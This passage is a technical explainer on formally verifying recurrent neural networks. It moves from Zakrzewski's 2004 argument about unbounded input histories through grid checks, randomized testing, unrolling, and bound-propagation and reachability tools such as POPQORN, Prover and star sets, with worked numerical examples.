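# Verifying recurrent neural networks: long input histories, finite memory and simulation-based checks

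## Recurrent networks and the problem of checking them

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries some numbers forward from each step to the next. Its output therefore depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one, which suits it to signals that unfold over time, such as sensor readings, prices or text. Verifying a neural network means establishing that a stated property holds for every input the network may receive. For a recurrent network, that means every sequence of inputs, and these sequences have no fixed length. The engineer Radoslaw Zakrzewski argued in a patent application, *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets* (2004), that this makes a guarantee practically impossible. He thought that testing the network on randomly drawn sequences avoids the difficulty but may take a lot of computing.

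### What it means to verify a network

A feedforward network is the simpler case because it has no recurrence. It maps one list of numbers to another, and the same input always gives the same output. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) describe such a network as a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the output to the next layer.

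One of Bollig's examples has two inputs and three intermediate units, and it returns exactly the larger input. Another has the same shape but different weights, and it comes close to the maximum only for some inputs. It returns 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, but 107.9 for 100 and 0. The last error is larger because one of the three units drops to zero in that region and no longer offsets the other two.

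Verification is meant to catch corner cases by determining whether a precise property holds for every input in a given set. For example, the property might be that whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 100, the output is within 1 of the larger. Much of what people want from a network is hard to state this precisely. As Bollig points out, it is extremely hard to write down exactly which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. It is much easier to write down that small changes to a picture must not change its label, or that a credit decision must not depend on a sensitive attribute.

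Deterministic verification gives a stronger guarantee than randomized verification. If a network passes a deterministic check, the property holds for every admissible input. Randomized verification runs the network on inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. If none of them violates the property, we can infer an upper bound on the failure probability, which is the chance that an input from that distribution violates the property. In the flawed maximum network, the error exceeds 1 on a thin strip that makes up about 3% of the admissible square. A hundred uniformly random inputs would all miss the strip about one time in twenty-five. If the strip were a thousand times thinner, they would almost certainly all miss it.

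A randomized result therefore needs two numbers: ε, the failure probability to be ruled out, and δ, the largest accepted chance that a network failing more often than ε passes the test. Zakrzewski points out that δ is not the probability that the network being tested fails more often than ε. Calculating that probability requires an assumption, made before the test, about how often networks of its kind fail.

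Researchers disagree about whether that is good enough for safety. In *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks*, Sidrane, Katz and colleagues (2022) object that the assurance fails if the sampling distribution is even slightly wrong, and they prefer guarantees that cover the whole input domain. An argument from Zakrzewski partly answers this objection. He argues that engineers check a network against a model of the physical system, which is itself an approximation, so some statistical uncertainty about the real system remains even after a deterministic proof. This justifies accepting a small extra uncertainty, but only if the stated distribution resembles the inputs the network will receive.

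### Recurrence, and a small example

A recurrent network applies the same rule at every step:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $y_t$ the output. The vector $h_t$ is the hidden state, the numbers that the network carries from one time step to the next ("hidden" because a user sees only inputs and outputs). In Bollig's definition $f$ and $g$ are ordinary feedforward layers, and a starting state $h_0$ completes the network. Written out in full, the third output is

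$$y_3 = g(f(f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3)),$$

which contains every input so far. The whole sequence $x_1, \dots, x_t$ is the input history.

A network whose hidden state is a single number is enough to show most of what follows, and this one will serve as the running example:

$$h_t = \tanh(0.9\,h_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_t), \qquad y_t = h_t, \qquad -1 \le x_t \le 1, \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. Suppose the inputs are 1, 0, 0. Then

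$$h_1 = \tanh(0.9 \cdot 0 + 0.5 \cdot 1) = \tanh(0.5) \approx 0.462,$$
$$h_2 = \tanh(0.9 \cdot 0.462 + 0.5 \cdot 0) \approx \tanh(0.416) \approx 0.393,$$
$$h_3 = \tanh(0.9 \cdot 0.393 + 0.5 \cdot 0) \approx \tanh(0.354) \approx 0.340.$$

If the first input is −1 instead, the three states are −0.462, −0.393 and −0.340. In both cases the second and third inputs are zero, but the outputs at step three differ by 0.68, so the last two inputs alone do not determine the output.

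The length of the history also matters. With an input of 1 at every step, the output rises from 0.462 to 0.724, 0.818 and then 0.844. No other history of the same length gives a higher output, because both weights are positive and tanh is increasing. The property "the output never exceeds 0.83" therefore holds for every history of up to three steps but fails at the fourth, and even a thorough check that stopped at three steps would miss the failure.

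In the running example, $f$ is a single feedforward layer, so the model is a simple recurrent network, also known as an Elman network. Gated networks, mainly the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), add gates. These are numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the hidden state and the input, that set how much of the old state is kept at each step. State-space models such as Mamba have an update that is linear in the state, $h_t = T_t h_{t-1} + u_t$. In Mamba, the coefficients $T_t$ and $u_t$ depend on the input but, unlike the gates of an LSTM or GRU, never on $h$. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, show that this difference matters a good deal for verification.

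State-space models have also brought recurrence back into large models. Transformers, the design behind most large language models, instead use attention, in which each new token (a word or piece of a word) draws directly on the earlier ones. Mamba replaces attention with a recurrence inspired, according to *CLASP* (2026), by recurrent networks and control theory. Developers now combine the two kinds of layer in hybrid models. NVIDIA (2025) introduced a family of these hybrids, Nemotron 3, with contexts of up to a million tokens, and its largest member has 550 billion parameters (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). *ReplaySSM* (Dao, 2026) speeds up the handling of the recurrent state in four hybrid models, two of them in the 120-billion-parameter class. Input histories can now run to a million steps, but most verifiers for recurrent and other sequence models, as Xie and Alanwar note, still work on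 inputs of a given length and need more computation as that length grows.

### The argument of 2004

Zakrzewski came to the problem through his work on aircraft fuel gauges at Goodrich's Fuel & Utility Systems in Vergennes, Vermont. No sensor directly measures the mass of fuel in a moving aircraft, so a gauging system has to infer it from quantities such as fuel height, temperature and acceleration. A trained feedforward network can do this, but getting one approved for flight was harder because civil aviation scrutinises novel algorithms closely. Zakrzewski (2001) observed in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* that a reputation for unpredictability had also held neural networks back.

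Zakrzewski argues in *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software* that although training can be unpredictable, a trained feedforward network is a fixed mapping, in principle no harder to certify than a look-up table. His check ran the network at every point of a regular grid and used a bound on how fast the output can change to cover the gaps between points. *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator* (Zakrzewski, 2002) extended the method from networks that replace a table to networks that estimate an unknown quantity. Checking every grid point was feasible because a few numbers describe the state of a fuel tank. The example in his patent uses five: two attitude angles, the height of the fuel surface, the temperature and the size of the acceleration. A typical fuel-gauging grid had one to ten million points.

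Fuel sloshes, though. A single snapshot of the sensors does not determine how much fuel there is while the surface is moving, and the sensors themselves lag behind rapid changes. Rabelo, Walker and Zakrewski, in *Liquid gauging apparatus using a time delay neural network* (the patent misspells his name), therefore gave the network past readings as extra inputs. That network is still feedforward, but every delay adds another input for each delayed sensor: four probes with three delays each make sixteen inputs. A grid can cope with only a few of these. (Not everyone agrees that a fuel gauge should use past readings at all. Sidrane and colleagues, whose case study is also an aircraft fuel gauge, avoid them because errors in the estimate could then carry over from one moment to the next.)

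A recurrent network keeps the past in its hidden state. In his patent on the grid method, Zakrzewski set such networks aside, remarking that they might raise concerns about stability, but he returned to them in 2004. His conference paper, Zakrzewski (2004), *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, proposed random testing as an alternative to the grid, since the amount of testing needed does not depend on the problem's dimension. The argument about recurrent networks appears in the related patent application, which Simmonds Precision Products filed in Europe on 26 March 2004. Zakrzewski (2011) is the American patent with the same title.

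The argument occupies paragraph 104 of the application's 119. It is eight sentences long and has no formula and no experiment. Split into single claims, it has six premises:

1. The output of a recurrent network depends on an infinite history of past inputs, so the space to be searched has infinitely many dimensions.
2. The cost of deterministic checking grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.
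3. A stable network forgets: the influence of an input weakens as the input recedes into the past, so a finite window of recent inputs is enough.
4. That window still has too many dimensions for a grid.
5. The number of random tests needed does not depend on the number of dimensions.
6. Each random test is now a long simulated sequence, so the total computation may be too large to carry out.

Infinite input histories and exponential growth in computation together rule out a deterministic check. If the network forgets old inputs, the check only has to cover a finite window, but that window is still too large. Random testing remains possible, though the computational burden then comes from the length of each test rather than the number of tests. Zakrzewski hedges nearly all of these points, writing that the window's dimension "may exceed practical limits" and that the computational load "may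 not be feasible".

The running example gives some idea of how well the steps of the argument hold. Strictly, a network that starts at step 1 has received only finitely many inputs at any moment, and "infinite" means that there is no upper limit to their number. In that sense the first premise holds exactly, because tanh is strictly increasing and so changing $x_1$ changes every later output, if only by a tiny amount. The example also shows forgetting, as the value falls from 0.462 to 0.393 to 0.340 after a single input of 1. But Zakrzewski makes forgetting conditional on stability, which has to be established for each network. He also claims that random testing needs no more samples for a problem with 200 dimensions than for one with two. Sidrane and colleagues accept that his sample counts, on the order of ten billion, are manageable, provided that the system is fast to evaluate. That condition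 is harder for a recurrent network to meet, because every test requires running a whole sequence.

The weakest point in the 2004 argument seems to be the assumption that every deterministic method must use a grid. The number of points in a grid does grow exponentially with dimension. By Zakrzewski's count, a coarse grid needs about four million points in five dimensions and more than $10^{26}$ in twenty. Sidrane and colleagues verified their fuel-gauge network without a grid, by translating the network and a model of the measurements into a single optimization problem and solving for the largest possible error. Their network was feedforward, so the result does not refute the claim about recurrent ones, but it does show that a deterministic method need not use a grid.

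In the running example, the input history gains a dimension at every step, while the hidden state remains one number between −1 and 1. Past inputs can affect future outputs only through that number, so checking over hidden states instead of input histories would be a one-dimensional problem, however long the network had been running.

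## Why a grid of test inputs grows out of reach

When Zakrzewski wrote that recurrent networks are practically impossible to verify deterministically, he had a particular check in mind, the one he had built for feedforward networks. It starts from a lower and an upper limit for each of the network's $n$ inputs, so that the admissible inputs fill an $n$-dimensional box. The engineer divides each input's range into $N$ equal intervals, which cuts the box into small cells, and runs the network at every corner of every cell. Since $N$ intervals have $N+1$ end points, the number of runs is

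$$M = (N+1)^n.$$

### Covering the gaps between grid points

On their own, these runs prove nothing about the inputs in between. Take a network with one input between 0 and 1 and three hidden units:

$$f(x) = 200\max(0,\,x-0.51) - 400\max(0,\,x-0.525) + 200\max(0,\,x-0.54).$$

Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 1. With $N = 20$, the grid points are 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on, and the output is zero at all 21. But between 0.51 and 0.54, where there are no grid points, the output rises to 3 and falls back to zero. A network that returned zero everywhere would give the same 21 results. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verifier for neural networks, mentions that earlier certification work had tested an aircraft collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even that many tests cannot prove that a continuous network has no faults.

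What closes the gaps is a limit on how fast the output can change. This limit, known as a Lipschitz constant, is a number $K$ such that

$$|f(v) - f(z)| \le K\,\lVert v - z\rVert$$

for any two inputs $v$ and $z$. Zakrzewski calculates $K$ from the network's weights and pictures its effect in one dimension as a pair of cones. Starting from a grid point, the output can rise or fall with a slope of at most $K$, so the graph between two neighbouring grid points has to stay where their cones overlap. If the outputs at the two points are $y_1$ and $y_2$ and the spacing is $h$, the highest point of the overlap is

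$$\frac{y_1 + y_2}{2} + \frac{K h}{2}.$$

In the example, the steepest slope is 200 and the spacing is 0.05, so the 21 zeros prove only that the output never exceeds 5. The check does not pass, and the engineer has to refine the grid. A spacing of 0.01 puts grid points at 0.52 and 0.53, where the output is 2, which reveals the fault. If the steepest slope had been 2, the original 21 points would have proved that the output never exceeds 0.05.

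A value of $K$ calculated from the weights is often larger than the true steepest slope. One of Zakrzewski's formulas multiplies the sizes of each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights and adds up the products. Here that gives 200 + 400 + 200 = 800, four times the true value, because the sum does not account for how the units offset one another. The grid must then be four times finer in every direction, which with five inputs means about a thousand times as many points. Zakrzewski suggests calculating a separate limit for each cell, since within a small cell most units are far from their steepest.

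The gaps between grid points also get harder to cover as inputs are added. With several inputs, Zakrzewski's bound for a grid cell is the average output over the cell's corners, plus or minus $K$ times the average distance from one corner to all the corners, including itself. That distance is half the grid spacing with one input and about three times the spacing with twenty, so the same spacing and the same $K$ give a guarantee about six times looser.

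To check accuracy instead of a fixed limit, the engineer compares the network with a reference function. Zakrzewski (2001) evaluated the error at the grid points and used the growth rates of both functions to bound the error between them. The reference was a look-up table, which stores correct values on a grid and interpolates between them. A table needs no growth limit, because an interpolated value always lies between the smallest and largest of the entries around it. Zakrzewski considered this the only substantial difference between a table and a trained network for certification. In *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002) extended the technique to networks built from polynomials. The technique became the basis of a software tool that the US aviation regulator, the FAA, was then qualifying.

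Checking accuracy requires the correct output at every grid point, and in many control tasks nobody knows it. Zakrzewski notes in the 2004 application that this may be the reason for using a network. He counts it against the deterministic method and adds that a random test needs only a result of success or failure from each simulation run. But the limitation applies only to accuracy. A property such as "the output never exceeds 0.83" needs no reference value, and Zakrzewski treats such limits separately in his earlier patent. An engineer could also record success or failure at each grid point, but that result changes abruptly, so there is no growth limit to extend it to the next grid point.

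Another solution is to remove the gaps. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, put a rounding step in front of a collision-avoidance network, so the network only receives inputs on the grid. Running the network at all 860,672 grid points took less than a second and settled every property of that kind exactly, without needing $K$. The drawback is that the aircraft acts on rounded readings. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable for collision avoidance because earlier simulations had shown that using the nearest table entry works well.

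### What each extra input costs

Zakrzewski works out the running time for $N = 20$, which he calls rather coarse. He assumes a computer that evaluates the network and the reference function 20 million times a second. The figures below for 5, 10 and 20 inputs are his, except the running time for 5 inputs. The other figures follow from the same formula.

| Inputs | Grid points | Time |
|---|---|---|
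| 5 | 4.08 × 10⁶ | 0.2 seconds |
| 8 | 3.78 × 10¹⁰ | about half an hour |
| 10 | 1.67 × 10¹³ | just under 10 days |
| 12 | 7.36 × 10¹⁵ | about 12 years |
| 20 | 2.78 × 10²⁶ | over 400 billion years |

Each new input multiplies the work by 21. Faster hardware helps little, since a computer a million times faster could handle only four more inputs in the same time. That computer would still need more than 400,000 years for twenty inputs.

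The fuel gauges needed one to ten million grid points, which puts them near the top of this table. Zakrzewski laid the grid over the few properties of the tank that determine the sensor readings, regardless of how many sensors a gauge had, and used a simulation to calculate the readings at each point. Sensor noise needs a separate allowance of $K$ times the largest possible noise, which refining the grid does not reduce.

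Engineers still use grids when a network has few inputs. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) checked simplified collision-avoidance networks at every grid point and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. They split the horizontal system into 40 networks with 53,792 grid points each and the vertical system into nine with 4,053,465 each. Their guarantee covers only the grid points, so in flight the system would move each reading to the nearest one. The simplified horizontal system holds both aircraft at a fixed speed, and covering the full specification of the real horizontal system would take about 1.2 billion points for each part. Checking that many points at Zakrzewski's speed would take about a minute, so a grid remains practical for a problem of this size.

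### From a few delays to an unlimited history

Grids quickly become too large to check for time-dependent networks. In a time-delay network, every delayed reading is another input. A gauge with four probes and no delays needs 194,481 grid points at $N = 20$, which take a hundredth of a second to check. Adding three delays to each probe gives sixteen inputs and $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ points, which would take more than two million years.

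Most of those points describe fuel levels that jump around between readings in a way no real tank would produce, so the grid needs fewer points than this count suggests. Suppose that each reading can differ from the previous one by at most two grid steps. Then each delayed reading has at most five possible values instead of 21, and the total falls to about $5 \times 10^{13}$ points, or four weeks of computing. The growth is slower but still exponential, and a fourth delay on each probe would multiply the work by 625.

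Inputs older than a time-delay network's longest delay don't affect its output, but a recurrent network has no such cut-off. In the running example, changing the first input changes every later output. No finite number of past inputs therefore determines the output exactly, and a full description of the history needs one coordinate for every past step.

Each reading in the history adds a dimension to the grid. At ten readings a second, a rate that Zakrzewski uses as an example for avionics, a single signal produces 20 dimensions in two seconds and 36,000 in an hour. In the running example, a grid with 21 values per input contains 9,261 histories of three steps, and none of them takes the output above 0.83. Of the 194,481 histories of four steps, only the one with an input of 1 at every step does. If all of those had passed, the engineer would have had to check five steps, then six, and so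 on, because there is no final grid when histories can be any length. Limiting the history to a finite window would make the grid finite, but checking a window of only twenty steps would take 400 billion years, as it would for twenty ordinary inputs.

A grid can sometimes cover an unlimited history if the system's memory has only a few possible values. The collision-avoidance systems remember only the last advisory they gave the pilot, which has five possible values in the horizontal system and nine in the vertical one. Christensen and colleagues check every possible previous advisory together with every grid point for the current situation. If the system gives the same advisory as the reference table in all of these cases, the two also produce the same sequence of advisories over an encounter of any length, provided the situations lie on the grid. The hidden state of a recurrent network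 usually consists of real numbers, so its possible values cannot be listed in this way.

### Whether every deterministic method grows this way

Zakrzewski's second premise was that the cost of deterministic checking grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A cleverer choice of test points would not get round this. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, gives a short proof for functions on a unit cube whose growth limit is $L$ (distance here means the largest difference in any one coordinate). Divide the cube into $p^n$ smaller ones, and suppose that every test returns zero. If there are fewer tests than small cubes, at least one of the cubes contains no test. A function that departs from zero by $L/2p$ at the centre of that cube, and nowhere else outside it, fits every result and respects the growth limit. Ruling out a departure of size $\varepsilon$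 (here an error size, not a failure probability) therefore takes at least about

$$\left(\frac{L}{2\varepsilon}\right)^{n}$$

tests, and in the worst case no method of this kind beats a uniform grid. With a growth limit of 200 and a tolerance of 1, as in the three-unit example, that means 100 tests for one input and ten billion for five.

Methods that choose each test using earlier results can quickly find the highest output of many functions. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021) show in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* that proving it is the highest is harder. If a function is constant, one test finds its maximum, but a proof takes about $(L/\varepsilon)^n$ tests, because the function could have a bump anywhere between them. A well-trained network is close to this worst case, since its error is near zero almost everywhere.

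Both results assume that the tester knows only the growth limit and the outputs at the tested points. An engineer verifying a network usually has the weights as well. In the three-unit example, the engineer can calculate from the weights that the graph consists of straight pieces that meet at 0.51, 0.525 and 0.54. A function made of straight pieces reaches its maximum where two pieces meet or at an end of the range, so a deterministic check can find the exact maximum with five evaluations, at those three points and the two ends, without a grid. Verifiers for larger networks also use the internal calculations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent report on a yearly competition that compares the leading tools on speed and on the size of problem they can handle.

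Methods that use the weights also have an exponential worst case, because the number of straight pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units. Jia and Rinard compared their grid with ReluVal, a verifier of this kind, on one property of two collision-avoidance networks with five inputs. ReluVal took 0.6 seconds for a network with five layers of 50 units and 171 seconds for one with seven layers of 100. Running the networks at every grid point took 0.4 and 0.9 seconds, so the grid was faster on both, and its running time grew far less with network size. The second premise holds for grids and for any other method that uses only outputs. For methods that use the weights, running time does not depend on the number of inputs alone, so the premise does not rule out a deterministic check of a recurrent network.

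## Bounding many histories at once over a fixed length

A check that uses the weights can cover infinitely many histories in one calculation, as long as the engineer fixes their length in advance. If every history has $T$ steps, the recurrent network is equivalent to a feedforward network with $T$ times as many inputs, so verifiers for feedforward networks can check it.

### Unrolling

The conversion, known as unrolling, copies the network once per time step and passes the hidden state of each copy to the next. Three steps of the running example become

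$$y_3 = \tanh\bigl(0.9\tanh(0.9\tanh(0.5x_1) + 0.5x_2) + 0.5x_3\bigr).$$

This formula has three inputs and no recurrence, and it gives the same output as the recurrent network for every history of three steps, so anything proved about one over those histories also holds for the other. The copies reuse the same weights, but a verifier has to treat every copy of a unit as a separate unit. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, state that this adds $(t-1)n$ nodes for a network that carries $n$ numbers in its hidden state and runs for $t$ steps. With 100 numbers and 50 steps, that is 4,900 nodes.

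The extra nodes matter because exact verification can become much harder as a network grows. Many verifiers are designed for ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If the engineer knew which of these happens at each unit, the network would reduce to linear formulas and the check would be easy. But $N$ units allow up to $2^N$ combinations. A good solver rules out most of them without checking each one, but the problem is NP-complete, and every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. The exponent here is the number of units per step multiplied by the number of steps, rather than the number of inputs, as it was with a grid.

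In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) were the first to verify recurrent networks by unrolling them. Their test case was a controller with 16 ReLU units that keeps a pendulum upright by pushing it left or right with a fixed force. The pendulum starts up to three degrees to the right of vertical, possibly already moving further right, and the property to verify is that after $n$ steps it is no more than a chosen angle to the left. They approximated the pendulum with a second ReLU network and translated everything into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. These variables represent whether each unit is on or off.

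The check found a real fault. For three steps and a limit of π/70 (about 0.045) radians, the solver returned a run in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest. The controller pushes left at every step, and the pendulum ends 0.046 radians to the left and still falling.

Akintunde and colleagues checked up to eight steps, and the layout of the copies greatly affected the solving time. When they multiplied all the inputs by their weights at the start and carried the results along, the eight-step problem had 11,130 variables and took between four and twelve minutes. Carrying the raw inputs and applying the weights only where needed reduced this to 4,970 variables and 0.7 seconds. Solving times for exact methods are also erratic. With the faster layout and the widest angle, seven steps took 32 seconds, far longer than eight steps did, perhaps because a solver can stop as soon as it finds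 one counterexample.

Jacoby and colleagues later tried the same tool on a small speaker-recognition network over 180 steps, and it had not finished after 24 hours. (Their own method, which replaces unrolling with an invariant, took 2.5 seconds.)

### Carrying bounds from step to step

Bound propagation is faster than exact methods but less precise. At each step, it computes a set guaranteed to contain every value the network can take, without working out which combinations of values can occur. The simplest version keeps a lower and an upper limit for each number in the hidden state.

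In the running example, the hidden state starts at 0 and the first input lies between −1 and 1. The sum inside the tanh therefore lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and since tanh is increasing,

$$h_1 \in [\tanh(-0.5),\ \tanh(0.5)] \approx [-0.462,\ 0.462].$$

At the second step, $0.9\,h_1$ lies between −0.416 and 0.416, and $0.5\,x_2$ adds up to 0.5 in either direction:

$$h_2 \in [\tanh(-0.916),\ \tanh(0.916)] \approx [-0.724,\ 0.724].$$

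Both limits are exact, because an input of 1 at both steps gives 0.724. The upper limits for the next two steps are 0.818 and 0.844. The intervals therefore prove that the output never exceeds 0.83 for any history of up to three steps. They can't prove this for four steps, because the output can then exceed 0.83. The grid needed 9,261 runs for the same three steps, while the intervals needed three rounds of arithmetic and need only one more for each further step.

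Interval arithmetic does less well on a property that compares two steps, because it loses the connection between $h_1$ and $h_2$. Suppose the output must not change by more than 0.6 between the first step and the second. The intervals alone would allow a rise from −0.462 to 0.724, a change of 1.186. But the second output can only be 0.724 if the first was 0.462. The largest actual rise is 0.546, with inputs of −1 and then 1.

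A linear relaxation keeps part of that connection. It encloses the curve between two straight lines, one above and one below, over the range that the intervals allow. Between −0.916 and 0.916, for example, $\tanh(v)$ is never more than $0.84v + 0.046$. Substituting $v = 0.9\,h_1 + 0.5\,x_2$ gives

$$h_2 - h_1 \;\le\; 0.84(0.9\,h_1 + 0.5\,x_2) + 0.046 - h_1 \;=\; -0.244\,h_1 + 0.42\,x_2 + 0.046.$$

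The right-hand side has a maximum of about 0.58, when $h_1 = -0.462$ and $x_2 = 1$. By symmetry, the same limit applies to a fall, so the property holds. In a larger network, the verifier starts from the output and substitutes such lines backwards, one step at a time, until only the inputs remain.

If the bounds are too loose, the check simply fails to decide. The property may still be true, and the verifier returns "unknown".

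### What the first verifiers could certify

*POPQORN* (2019) applied linear relaxations to recurrent networks, including LSTMs and GRUs. Gated networks are harder to bound because a gate multiplies one curved function by another, so the verifier must bound a curved surface with planes instead of a curve with lines. As *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) explains, the method certifies a classification when the lower bound on the correct label's score is above the upper bound on every other score. A binary search then finds the largest input change that the method can certify. The tests covered handwritten digits, pen strokes and short questions, and one of the digit networks had 32 hidden units.

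POPQORN was slow because it ran a computationally intensive optimization for every operation in the network. Later verifiers, including Cert-RNN (2021), tried to improve on it. According to the survey, one successor produced tighter bounds and ran at least 19 times as fast.

Prover, the verifier that Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, finds its planes by sampling points on the surface, fitting a plane to them and shifting it until it lies entirely on one side of the surface. The tightest plane for each operation does not always give the tightest bound for the network, so Prover also computes several planes for each operation and adjusts their mixture to suit the particular proof. In a small example with a single LSTM cell, Prover had to show that the correct score exceeded the other one. The best-fitting planes gave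 a lower bound of −0.11 on the difference, which was too low to prove this. Adjusting the mixture raised the bound to 0.01.

On an LSTM with 32 units that read an image of a digit in seven slices, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image to bound the effect of changes to the first slice. Prover took 348 seconds with adjustable planes and 65 seconds without them.

Sequence length affected Prover's success much more than network width. Ryou and colleagues allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.01 and tested 100 correctly classified images. With the image cut into four slices, they certified 91% for an LSTM with 32 units and 95% for one with 128. With seven slices and 32 units, the share was 63%. The same pixels could change by the same amounts in both cases, so the main difference is the number of recurrent steps. (The networks were trained separately, and the seven-slice one may also be somewhat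 more fragile.)

Prover was also the first to certify speech classifiers based on recurrent networks. It was tested on recordings of 35 spoken words, using a network with two LSTM layers of 50 units. It certified 75% of the examples against noise 110 decibels below the signal and 46% against noise 100 decibels below. Even the louder noise has only a hundred-thousandth of the signal's peak amplitude, which is less than one rounding step of 16-bit audio at full volume. The largest model Ryou and colleagues tried had four layers of 256 units and classified movements from up to six seconds of motion-sensor data.

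Star sets are another way to keep track of how values depend on one another. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, define one as all the points

$$c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \quad\text{with}\quad C\alpha \le d,$$

where $c$ is a centre, the $v_i$ are directions, and the linear constraints $C\alpha \le d$ limit how far the set extends along them. A weighted sum changes only the centre and the directions, so the verifier can follow it exactly. Because the coefficients $\alpha_i$ stay the same, two hidden states that depend on the same input remain linked. At a ReLU unit whose input can be positive or negative, the verifier either splits the star in two, which is exact, or encloses both parts in a larger one. *NNV* (2020), which introduced a verification tool of that name, reports that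 stars are much faster to work with than general polyhedra.

*Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) extended NNV to LSTMs. The tutorial *Recurrent Neural Networks* on NNV's website checks a ReLU network over 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps, with changes of up to 0.01 at each step. According to the tutorial, most short sequences pass, but longer ones more often return "unknown" because the overestimates build up.

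### Splitting and exact sets in 2026

A limited amount of exact case analysis can tighten bounds that are too loose. The relaxation of a ReLU unit is inexact only when the unit's input could be either positive or negative. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, therefore start from POPQORN's bounds and, where these are too loose to prove robustness, split such a unit into its two cases. In their example, the unit's input lies between −0.04 and 0.09. Before the split, the correct label's score is at least 0.18 but another label's could be as high as 0.21, so the proof fails. After the split, these bounds become 0.23 and 0.19 in the positive case, and 0.27 and 0.17 in the negative case. The correct label scores higher in both cases, which completes the proof.

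The tool ZeroSplitVerifier estimates how much each unit contributes to the output and shortlists the most influential ones. It splits the earliest of these first, because a split at an early step tightens the bounds at every later step.

Lin and Hong increased the permitted change to each image until POPQORN's bounds first failed, then counted how often splitting made the proof succeed at that size. The figures below are for 64-unit networks that read small colour photographs as sequences. Each figure is the number of failed proofs, out of 50, that succeeded with splitting, not the share of images certified at a fixed size of change.

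| Steps | ReLU network | tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 30 |
| 12 | 26 | 15 |
| 24 | 12 | 11 |
| 32 | 12 | 4 |

The longest sequences in the study were pen strokes of 45 steps. On these, splitting made 3 of 50 failed proofs succeed for the ReLU network of the same width and 6 of 50 for the tanh network. For an LSTM with eight units, the number fell from 38 of 49 at two steps to 15 of 50 at seven. The tool makes a limited number of splits, which remove a smaller part of the accumulated error on longer sequences. More splits would help, but each one can double the number of cases, so the amount of computation becomes exponential again in the worst case.

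In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) compute the exact set of reachable states without unrolling the network. They represent it with hybrid zonotopes, which resemble stars but have extra variables that can only be −1 or 1. For each ReLU unit that could be on or off, one of these variables records which it is, so a single set can hold every case.

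In the example, a recurrent network with four memory units models a pair of carts in a system of springs and dampers, and another with eight controls them. Starting from a range of positions and velocities, Zhang and Xu computed the exact set of states at each step up to the fifth. The description of this set needed three on/off variables at the second step and nine at the fifth. That is still easy to handle, but the description keeps growing with the number of steps even though the method doesn't unroll the network. To limit this growth, they treat only a chosen number of units exactly and relax the others.

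The method also works backwards from an unsafe region, finding every starting state from which the system reaches that region after a given number of steps, and so produces actual unsafe sequences. The sets are exact for the two networks, but the network that models the carts is an approximation.

### Why the bounds loosen with length

Carrying an interval forward takes the same amount of arithmetic at every step, so the cost grows only in proportion to the length. The error can grow much faster, because each step starts from a set that is already too large. In gated and tanh networks, part of the error comes from enclosing curved functions. But it can also grow in a network with no curved functions at all, as Xie and Alanwar show with a hidden state of two numbers:

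$$h_t = 0.6\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} h_{t-1} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} x_t, \qquad -\varepsilon \le x_t \le \varepsilon, \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

(Here ε is the largest size of an input, not a failure probability.) If we plot the two numbers as a point in the plane, the matrix rotates the point by 45 degrees and moves it about 15% closer to the origin. Each input then shifts the point by at most 0.71ε. Old shifts shrink by 15% at every step, so even if they all pointed the same way, their total could never exceed

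$$\frac{0.71\,\varepsilon}{1 - 0.85} \approx 4.7\,\varepsilon.$$

Interval propagation encloses the states in a square with sides parallel to the axes. Suppose the square reaches a distance $r$ from the origin along each axis. Its corners are then $1.41r$ from the origin. The matrix turns the square onto one corner and shrinks it, which leaves the corners on the axes at a distance of $1.2r$. To enclose this diamond, the new square has to reach $1.2r$ along each axis, so it is 20% larger than the old one, although every point inside has moved closer to the origin. Adding the input gives

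$$r_t = 1.2\,r_{t-1} + 0.5\,\varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_t = 2.5\,\varepsilon\,(1.2^t - 1).$$

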